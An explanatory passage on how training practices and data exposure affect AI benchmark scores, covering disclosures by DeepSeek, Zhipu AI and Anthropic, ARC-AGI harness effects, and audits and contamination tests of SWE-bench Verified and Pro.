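Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish long reports on how they trained them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes 1,827 synthetic environments with 4,417 tasks. An AI agent made them by taking a category such as travel planning, filling a database with information from the web and writing tools to search it. The agent then wrote tasks, each with a solution and a program to check answers, and gradually made them harder. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These were only about 5% of the tasks it lists for training agents. The rest included 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks.

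DeepSeek tested the finished model on several tool-use benchmarks. In one of them, τ²-bench, the model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. DeepSeek says the environments and toolsets in these benchmarks "were not encountered during RL training". If so, the model had no reinforcement learning on the benchmarks' own tasks or on other tasks in the same environments. The statement does not cover supervised training, which included examples produced by specialised models, and it does not rule out training on web text about the benchmarks.

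The statement could also be true of a model trained in similar environments. DeepSeek prints one of its synthetic tasks, which is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou under rules about hotel prices and restaurant ratings. The model has to use tools to look up hotels, restaurants and transport. Helping an airline's customers also involves looking up records and following rules, though it adds a conversation with a customer. DeepSeek calls the benchmarks "out-of-domain", which is fair if a domain means a particular set of tools, but overstates the difference if it means a kind of work.

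DeepSeek's tests are also a counterexample to the argument from availability. The company ran all models on two of the benchmarks, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, in an internal environment, which it warns might differ slightly from the official one. So it had working versions of both benchmarks, but it says it did no reinforcement learning in them.

DeepSeek makes its statement only about tool-use benchmarks, not about Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model scored 46.4%, or the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The omission doesn't show how close the model's training came to those two benchmarks. The same statement could have been false for coding even if DeepSeek had kept every test task out of training, because its coding tasks came from real software projects on GitHub, as those of SWE-bench Verified do, and coding agents use much the same tools everywhere. The model almost certainly practiced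 on similar coding tasks.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reports more than 10,000 software environments and "thousands of diverse and verifiable terminal-agent environments". Zhipu AI made the terminal tasks in two ways. In the first, language models invented new tasks from a set of real examples, and agents built and refined them. In the second, a coding agent turned web pages about programming into tasks and revised each task until it passed automatic checks. Both methods produced tasks with an instruction, a container and test scripts, in the format of Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench 2.0.

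This confirms that GLM-5 practiced in environments very similar to Terminal-Bench's, but it neither shows nor rules out that the model trained on any of the 89 test tasks. In describing how it made the terminal tasks, Zhipu AI does not mention checking them for overlap with Terminal-Bench. The agent could therefore have written a near copy of a benchmark task from a web page that discussed it, without anyone intending this.

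Zhipu AI is more explicit about a different test, MRCR, which measures whether a model can find the right passage in a very long conversation that contains several similar ones. It writes that it trained GLM-5 on "a small proportion of MRCR-like data", with variants that extend OpenAI's original design. A high MRCR score for GLM-5 would therefore be evidence of a trained skill, and weaker evidence that the model handles long documents well in general.

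Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists training environments for "code debugging, terminal operations, web development, and general tool use". This list, too, confirms that the model trained in environments similar to the benchmarks, but it doesn't identify the exact tasks. The report also plots the model's SWE-bench scores as reinforcement learning proceeds, so Xiaomi's researchers ran the benchmark repeatedly during training. If they used the curve to decide when to stop or which version to keep, that was selection use, but the curve alone does not show that they did.

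### What a search for overlap can exclude

Pi and colleagues at NVIDIA did search for overlap. They trained Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at about 490,000 tasks in a terminal. Some tasks were existing mathematics and coding problems in a new format, and others were written by a language model. Before training, the researchers removed every prompt that shared a run of 14 words or word fragments with a benchmark task.

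The largest model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%, or from about 3 tasks to about 24. The filter makes it unlikely that verbatim copies of the test instructions caused this gain, but it would miss reworded tasks and does not cover Qwen3's earlier training text. The gain most plausibly came from practice with similar tasks in the same format. It was uneven across subjects. The pass rate on 24 software engineering tasks rose from 5% to 32%, while the model still solved none of the four mathematics tasks.

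The researchers also used Terminal-Bench to make choices about training. They chose DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher partly because it did well on the benchmark, and they used benchmark scores to compare ways of filtering and ordering the training data. Using the benchmark for selection probably raised the final result slightly, but it cannot account for a gain of 24 points, since the margin of error on each score is about two points.

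In one of these comparisons, a small model that imitated all 264,207 attempts at the newly written tasks scored 12.4%, while one that imitated only the 83,448 successful attempts scored 5.1%. The larger number of examples may explain much of the difference, and Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts also teach a model how to recover from errors. Either way, the better model learned from the environments without using their graders. A developer could therefore truthfully state that a benchmark's grader never supplied a reward in training, even if it had trained a model on attempts at that benchmark's tasks.

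Pi and colleagues released their models and most of their synthetic data. *Tmax* (2026) released "all data, models, and code", including 13,565 environments for training agents in a terminal. Anyone can compare those environments with the 89 test tasks and look for both exact and reworded copies. This comparison can show how close the reinforcement learning came to the test, but it doesn't cover the text the original models were trained on before Tmax. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for most of the highest-scoring models. Pi and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the training data behind the leading terminal agents remained "largely undisclosed".

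## ARC-AGI and training on public tasks before a hidden test

ARC-AGI is a family of benchmarks made of abstract puzzles. Its makers publish some of the tasks for anyone to train on and hide the tasks that produce the official scores. Training on ARC-AGI is therefore not improper in itself, but the meaning of a score depends on which tasks the model trained on and which it was scored on. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its account of the training tasks.

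### One puzzle and four sets of tasks

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI format, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours.

Suppose that in the first example pair of an ARC-AGI task, the input contains a red shape of four cells and a blue shape of nine, and the output shows only the blue shape. In the second pair, the output keeps a large green shape and removes a small yellow one. The solver has to work out that the rule is to keep the largest shape, then apply it to a new input. It has two attempts to get every cell right. The next task follows a different rule. The tasks require only notions such as objects and counting that children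 acquire by about age four, and no language or factual knowledge.

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has four sets of tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, does the official scoring.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone, with answers | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone, with answers | Researchers' own tests |
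| Semi-private | 100 | ARC Prize, though the tasks pass through the servers of companies whose models it tests | Official scores of commercial models |
| Private | 100 | ARC Prize | Final scores in a competition that runs offline |

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles. A model that trains on the public puzzles and then attempts the hidden ones is doing new tasks in a familiar environment. Each task has its own rule, so the public answers don't directly help with the hidden tasks. But practice can teach a model how to read a grid, how to format an answer, and what kinds of rules the puzzle makers tend to use.

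### The correction to the Opus 4.5 system card

Anthropic wrote in the original system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it wrote that it had trained the model on "a reshuffled train/test split comprising both the public train and test sets". It also replaced a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores on the public test set (the public evaluation tasks in the table above) with one showing ARC Prize's semi-private scores. It added that all reported numbers came from a semi-private set on which it had not trained, which can be true only of the corrected card because the original chart showed public test scores.

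According to the corrected account, Anthropic apparently pooled the public tasks, shuffled them and divided them again, so some of the puzzles behind the chart were probably also in the training data. Readers of the first version would reasonably have concluded that the score measured performance on unseen puzzles, because they would have thought Anthropic trained the model on the 400 training tasks and tested it on the other 400.

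An invented example gives an idea of the possible size of the error. Suppose half of the 800 pooled tasks went into the new training portion, including about 200 of the old evaluation tasks. Suppose also that the model solves 95% of puzzles it trained on and 70% of comparable puzzles it has never seen. Its score on the old evaluation set would be:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The reader would mistake 82.5% for the model's success rate on new puzzles, which is actually 70%. Anthropic does not state how it divided the pool, so nobody outside the company can calculate the correct figure from the old chart. Anthropic could still have measured performance on unseen tasks with whatever portion it left out of training. An innocent reason to reshuffle is that the evaluation tasks are harder than the training tasks, and shuffling gives both portions the same mix of difficulty.

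The correction hardly changes what the semi-private score means. ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which are in neither public set. Under both versions of the card, the score measures performance on new puzzles after practice on the format. The correction shows only that the practice was broader, and perhaps better, because it included harder puzzles. The score could still be misleading if the semi-private tasks leaked through earlier tests of commercial models, a risk that Chollet and colleagues acknowledge, or if Anthropic's statement that it did not train on them is wrong. The correction is relevant to the second possibility, because a company that misdescribed one training set could misdescribe another. But Anthropic disclosed the mistake even though doing so weakened its own chart.

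Anthropic also writes that Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, "did not undergo any training specifically for ARC-AGI-2". But according to Chollet and colleagues, ARC-AGI-2's public training tasks come from ARC-AGI-1, so the model had already trained on the official training material for ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure the benefit of that training, because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder by design.

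### The dispute over o3

People had argued about this kind of practice a year earlier. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored about 5%. ARC Prize labelled the o3 results "tuned" and said that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. OpenAI had shared no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

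Critics, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that OpenAI barely mentioned the training in its presentation and encouraged readers to attribute the whole improvement to general reasoning. Defenders replied that the training set was meant to be used. Entrants in ARC competitions had always trained on these tasks, and Chollet and colleagues write that the public tasks are meant to teach test-takers all the basic concepts they will need. OpenAI staff added that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data.

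The defenders are right that OpenAI did not cheat, since it used the public set for its stated purpose and tested o3 on other puzzles. But the critics have the stronger argument about what the score means. Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the people who tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles needed no prior training to solve them. A model trained on 300 examples of the format is taking a somewhat different test. Some of that training may only make up for an awkward presentation, because a language model receives the grid as rows of digits while a person sees a picture. o3's score does not show how much of the training served that purpose.

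The most direct way to check how much the 300 puzzles helped o3 would have been to train it again without them. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at medium effort on the same set, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the puzzles, because this version differed from the tested model in other ways and used far less computing per puzzle. Estimating how much practice on the format adds to a score requires experiments in which the training is known.

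Since then, it has become hard to keep ARC material out of training data. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize reported that models used the benchmark's pairing of numbers and colours in their reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC's website, for example, shows the value 3 as green. A model that calls a 3 "green" without being told was almost certainly trained on ARC puzzles or text about them. This is strong evidence that the model has seen the format, but almost no evidence that it has seen the hidden tasks, because they use the same colours as the public ones.

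Competition entrants also train during the test itself. In test-time training, a program takes the demonstration pairs of a hidden puzzle, adjusts its weights until it can reproduce their outputs, and then answers the test input. Chollet and colleagues credit the method with the top scores of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 winner combined it with large numbers of artificial puzzles and reached 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Test-time training is fair because every entrant receives the demonstration pairs but not the answer. One program, CompressARC, has no other training. It starts from random weights and spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, which shows that some of these puzzles can be solved without practice on others.

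### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched the third version of ARC-AGI in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions at each step. No one tells the model the rules or the goal. It might press a key, see a block slide two cells to the left, and have to work out whether the block is a player, a wall or a lever.

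The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, out of roughly 500 members of the public who tested the games. To score 100%, a model must finish every level in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

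According to the blogger ddxgz, ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Unlike with the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize deliberately made these easier than the semi-private ones. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. Given the difference in difficulty, one would expect such a gap from a model that had trained on neither set, though on another benchmark it might suggest that the model had trained on the public tasks.

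At launch, the best verified score by a leading model on the semi-private games was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. General training sometimes hurt performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking a new game for a familiar one among three common failures. ARC Prize's *Results* records that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Astra achieved the perfect score with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing a model's memory. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

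### Better weights or a better harness

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. In July, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised a long record instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

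Other models show similar gaps. Claude Fable 5.2's best score is so far above its standard score that it presumably came from an adapter, though ARC Prize's results page does not state the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
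| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Each row uses the same model weights in both columns, so extra training cannot explain the difference. The ranking also depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and loses to it in the other.

Comparing scores from different columns leads to mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for building its launch of GPT-6 Astra on the 99.9%. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, this looks like a 92-point gain between models. About 55 of those points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from the change of harness. This split is rough because the adapter's effect varied with reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, and the adapter added 36 points at the highest but about 80 at "low", because the scores with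 the adapter were all above 96% while the standard ones ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Developers can tune a harness to a benchmark, just as they can tune a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose weights they left unchanged, Schema reached 99% on the public games. Selection accounts for part of that score, because Schema used Fable 5 to rerun any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better result. A larger uncertainty is how much of the solution the harness supplies. ARC Prize found that one early custom harness raised a model's score to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness's builders had written their understanding of certain games into it.

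According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule excludes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and permits general settings open to all users. This distinction seems sensible. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves gives it no information about the games, and people who took the test could remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. It defends the standard harness by arguing that a truly general system should cope with a minimal interface, and that using the same interface for everyone makes comparisons fair.

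However, weights and harness are not completely separable. OpenAI explains that it trains its models with their private reasoning retained, as in its products. The standard harness departs from those training conditions, and the adapter restores them, so some of GPT-6.2 Astra's 30 points may reflect how well its training matched the adapter. A model trained to keep good visible notes would presumably lose less on the standard harness, which may be one reason for Fable 5.2's smaller gap.

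*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry and distinguishes what the agent learns during a game from what it gains through weight training. During a game, the agent learns only by writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but one chosen submission in each track used weights from reinforcement learning on the agent's own recorded attempts. The best submissions scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

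Training might explain commercial models' improvement on the standard harness, but developers have disclosed little about it. Opus 4.8 scored about 1.4%. Two months later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar games, though nothing shows that it did. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Fable 5. Practice on ARC-like games would produce this pattern, but so might differences in scoring or harness between the two tests. Testing on ARC Prize's hidden games cannot settle whether practice raised the score, because they share their format with the public games, and a model that had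 practised on that format would do better on both.

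## SWE-bench Verified and signs of exposure visible from outside

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming until 2026, come from public software projects. Anyone can find the tasks and their solutions online, so they cannot be hidden like the puzzles ARC Prize invents for its tests. Outsiders have therefore looked for signs of exposure in the models' output. OpenAI published the best-known evidence in February 2026, showing that three leading models could reproduce details of the benchmark's tasks or the code behind them. This shows that the models' training data included the code or text about it, but it is almost no evidence that anyone trained them on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

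### From a bug report to a graded task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report faults as "issues". Programmers propose repairs in "pull requests", which often include new tests. SWE-bench contains 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects, each with the pull request that resolved it.

One task comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break because its pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The programmer who fixed the bug replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string. That fix is the task's reference patch.

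OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair, and edits the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. For the Django task, such a test might submit a username with a line break and expect a rejection. Tests in the second group passed before the repair and must still pass, to catch edits that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

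OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Most are small. According to the difficulty labels used in *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), 455 of the 500 would take less than an hour. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the reference patches in a sample of the tasks changed about 17 lines on average.

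### Which tasks OpenAI audited

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

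They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. The tests for one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue. A model that resolves the issue but gives its function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

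Some accounts of the audit get the selection of tasks wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 faulty tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes the 138 tasks as o3 failures and attributes 59.4% of those failures to test flaws. But o3 may have solved many of these tasks in some of its 64 runs, and OpenAI's figure is the share of audited tasks that were faulty, not the share of failures caused by faults.

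The audit therefore found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Because o3 solved them, their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may also accept bad ones.

OpenAI also found its first hint of exposure in the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, again from Django, required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Passing a test that requires an unstated name is much stronger evidence of exposure than passing an ordinary test. But OpenAI traces this detail to Django's release notes, which any programmer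 who follows Django might also have read.

### What the models recited

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the reference patch and the tests from the pull request. It had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its questions, the tested model's general instructions and the first words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared.

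Since GPT-5 had the answers, it could have given them away in its questions. OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for this, and its staff reviewed the examples it published. These examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username task. It produced a nearly exact summary of the issue, the old and new patterns, and the correct file and line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of a sentence from the issue, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It produced the condition that the repair had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
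- Claude Opus 4.5 received a description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and a request for the affected code. It quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word.

OpenAI overstates the match when it describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference patch. The answer was labeled approximate, and it contained the new lines but put them too early in the function, before Django checks for a username passed under another name. That mistake could lock users out of a site where they log in with an email address.

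The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repair deleted the lines that Opus 4.5 quoted. Anyone who takes the test receives those lines as part of the task. Opus 4.5 had almost certainly read Astropy's code, but it could have quoted the lines without having seen the repair.

OpenAI did not publish how often the questioning succeeded. With 500 tasks, three models and up to 15 turns, it could have produced as many as 22,500 replies, so a few striking examples do not show that recall was common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report rates for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details before seeing them. Every model recalled specific content from the patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks, and showed some sign of recall for more than 65%. The second figure appears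 to include tasks where a model named only the right file or function, which might reflect only general familiarity with Django.

### What a recited repair proves

Django's maintainers accepted the new username pattern, so a model could have read it in a later copy of Django's code without ever encountering SWE-bench. A model could have learned many other repairs the same way. Wu and colleagues examined six collections of bug-fixing tasks and found that The Stack v2, a large public dataset of code for training models, included more than 85% of the projects the tasks came from. More than half of the repairs were still present in the projects' later code.

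Gemini's answer is better evidence of contact with the benchmark itself, because Gemini produced it from an ID. The ID combines the project's name with the pull request's number, so Gemini's training data probably included either the benchmark's files or the GitHub page for that pull request. Both are on the web, so a developer could have collected either by accident.

None of this suggests reinforcement learning in the SWE-bench environment. Such training reinforces the model's own successful repairs, which may look quite different from the human one, and the model normally never sees the reference patch. A model could therefore have practised on all 500 tasks and still be unable to recite any of the patches. Exact wording points to training on text, including supervised training on collections of repairs, which could enable a model to recite dozens of patches without having attempted a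 task.

Recitation also does not show that the model needed its memory to solve the problem. Gemini could presumably work out the change from `$` to `\Z` on its own, as a good programmer can. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it gives no figures for how much better.

Some researchers look for signs of memorization in the repairs that models submit. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, compares successful solutions with the reference patches and finds too little similarity for word-for-word copying, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. Wu and colleagues explain that such comparisons can fail in both directions, because a model may arrive at the same patch by reasoning, or remember the idea of a repair and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* instead checks whether a model gives the same solution in separate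 sessions, on the theory that reasoning varies and memory does not. This works badly when there is one obvious solution, as in the username task, where every competent attempt might change the same character.

### The order of the questions

A different test avoids the problem of public code. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order in which a benchmark's file lists its questions. They join the questions into one long text and measure how probable the model finds it. They then shuffle the questions and measure again, many times. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order, so its rank among the shuffled versions should be random. The probability of a rank at least this high by luck is:

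p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. A more sensitive version of the test divides the file into about 50 sections and compares each section's published order with the average of its shuffles.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on text containing ten planted test sets. The sensitive version detected all seven sets planted at least ten times, in most cases with a p-value too small for their software to represent, but missed all three planted only once. In further trials, detection became possible at about two to four copies. They then tested several open models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and found little sign of widespread contamination.

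A positive result would be more informative than a model reciting a repair, because a model cannot learn the order of questions in a benchmark file by reading Django's code. But the method is hard to apply to SWE-bench and commercial models. It requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many companies do not provide. It also requires the tasks to be in an arbitrary order. If a file lists tasks by project and number, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it has never seen the file.

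A negative result would be only weak evidence that the model had not seen the tasks. The test detects copies of the file, but misses reworded tasks and repairs that the model read in the projects themselves. It would probably also miss exposure through reinforcement learning, which presents tasks separately and usually in random order.

### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a fix written after its training data ended, so researchers can compare its results on tasks from before and after that date. If the two groups are equally hard, better results on the older tasks suggest exposure.

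Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models the text of an issue and asked which files needed changes. In one version the models also received a list of the project's files, but they never saw any code. The comparison tasks came from BeetleBox, a collection drawn from other popular projects, and from two batches of SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new tasks. Both batches date from after the models' training cutoff, which the researchers put at November 2024. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

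| Tasks | Named every file, from issue text alone | Named every file, with the file list | Named at least one file, with the file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 28% | 74% |

The first column looks like strong evidence of exposure, and Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the benchmark's tasks. But Verified has no advantage over the January batch in the last column. Naming every file is harder when a repair affects several files, and repairs in Verified tend to be short. The two newer batches also differ by 15 points in the middle column, though the model cannot have trained on either, so differences in difficulty alone can produce large gaps.

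They probably do not explain everything. Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file from the issue text alone for 73% of Verified tasks and 35% of the January batch. It had clearly learned how the older projects are organized. It is less clear whether it had also learned the particular repairs, since many experienced Django programmers would find the right file from an issue about Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()`.

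Wu and colleagues divide the existing tasks instead of writing new ones. They first check whether a model can complete rare snippets from a project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. They then check whether each repair was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If programmers had since removed or rewritten the repair, a model trained only on the latest copy would not have seen it. The top system on the leaderboard solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the 174 whose repairs had disappeared. Across the top ten systems, scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms.

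Wu and colleagues report a larger effect on tasks that would take one to four hours, where every top-ten score fell by at least 20%. This result is based on very few tasks. One system solved 14 of the 42 such tasks and 6 of the 25 whose repairs had disappeared, so two more successes among those 25 would have nearly closed the gap between the two success rates. Seven of the ten systems also used closely related Claude models, so their lower scores are not independent confirmation of the effect.

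The division has two further weaknesses. Code that programmers later rewrote may have been harder to repair in the first place, which would exaggerate the effect of exposure. A model could also have seen the supposedly unseen repairs in an old copy of the project or in the pull request itself, which would make the comparison understate the effect. The trend over time is more persuasive. The fall shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for one from 2025, which suggests that newer models depend much less on having seen the repair.

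### Disguised tasks

Chen and colleagues kept the Verified tasks but disguised the projects. Their software reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software changed the names in the model's commands back to the originals, so the official tests could still grade the result. A model should do worse on the disguised version if it relied on memorised details, and about as well if it relied on general skill.

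| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its larger fall is not comparable with the others. Of the disguises tested separately, new names had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue did not change two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2 points, so the models were not simply recognising the text of the question.

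The test doesn't work if the disguise makes the tasks harder for a solver with no memory of them. For example, `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries and would slow down a human newcomer too. Chen and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but not conclusive. They ran the check on only one model, and if the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

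Even if the disguise is fair, the drop in score reflects familiarity with the projects as well as with the tasks. In one Django example, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same repair. A model's knowledge of Django helps people working on Django but not those working on a company's private code, for whom the lower score on the disguised projects is probably the better guide.

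### The gap between Verified and Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had questioned models about both benchmarks and found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro than on Verified, with no model reciting a complete reference patch for Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that Pro also draws on the history of real projects, some of them private, but sets longer and more realistic tasks.

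A model's scores on Verified and Pro are not enough to determine how much of its Verified score is due to exposure, because they don't show how much harder Pro is. Suppose a model scores 75% on Verified and 40% on Pro. If Pro's tasks are hard enough to lower an unexposed model's score by 35 points, exposure added nothing. If they would lower it by only 20 points, exposure to Verified may have added the other 15.

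Leading models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure was more than 50 points below Verified scores of 75% to 81%, but this gap later almost vanished. The models' exposure to Verified presumably did not fall in that time. They may have become better at long tasks, practised on similar ones or gained exposure to Pro, and the scores alone are not enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

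Faulty tasks also affect the gap. OpenAI audited Pro and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken. A separate review, with five software engineers per task, put the number at 249. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given by Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

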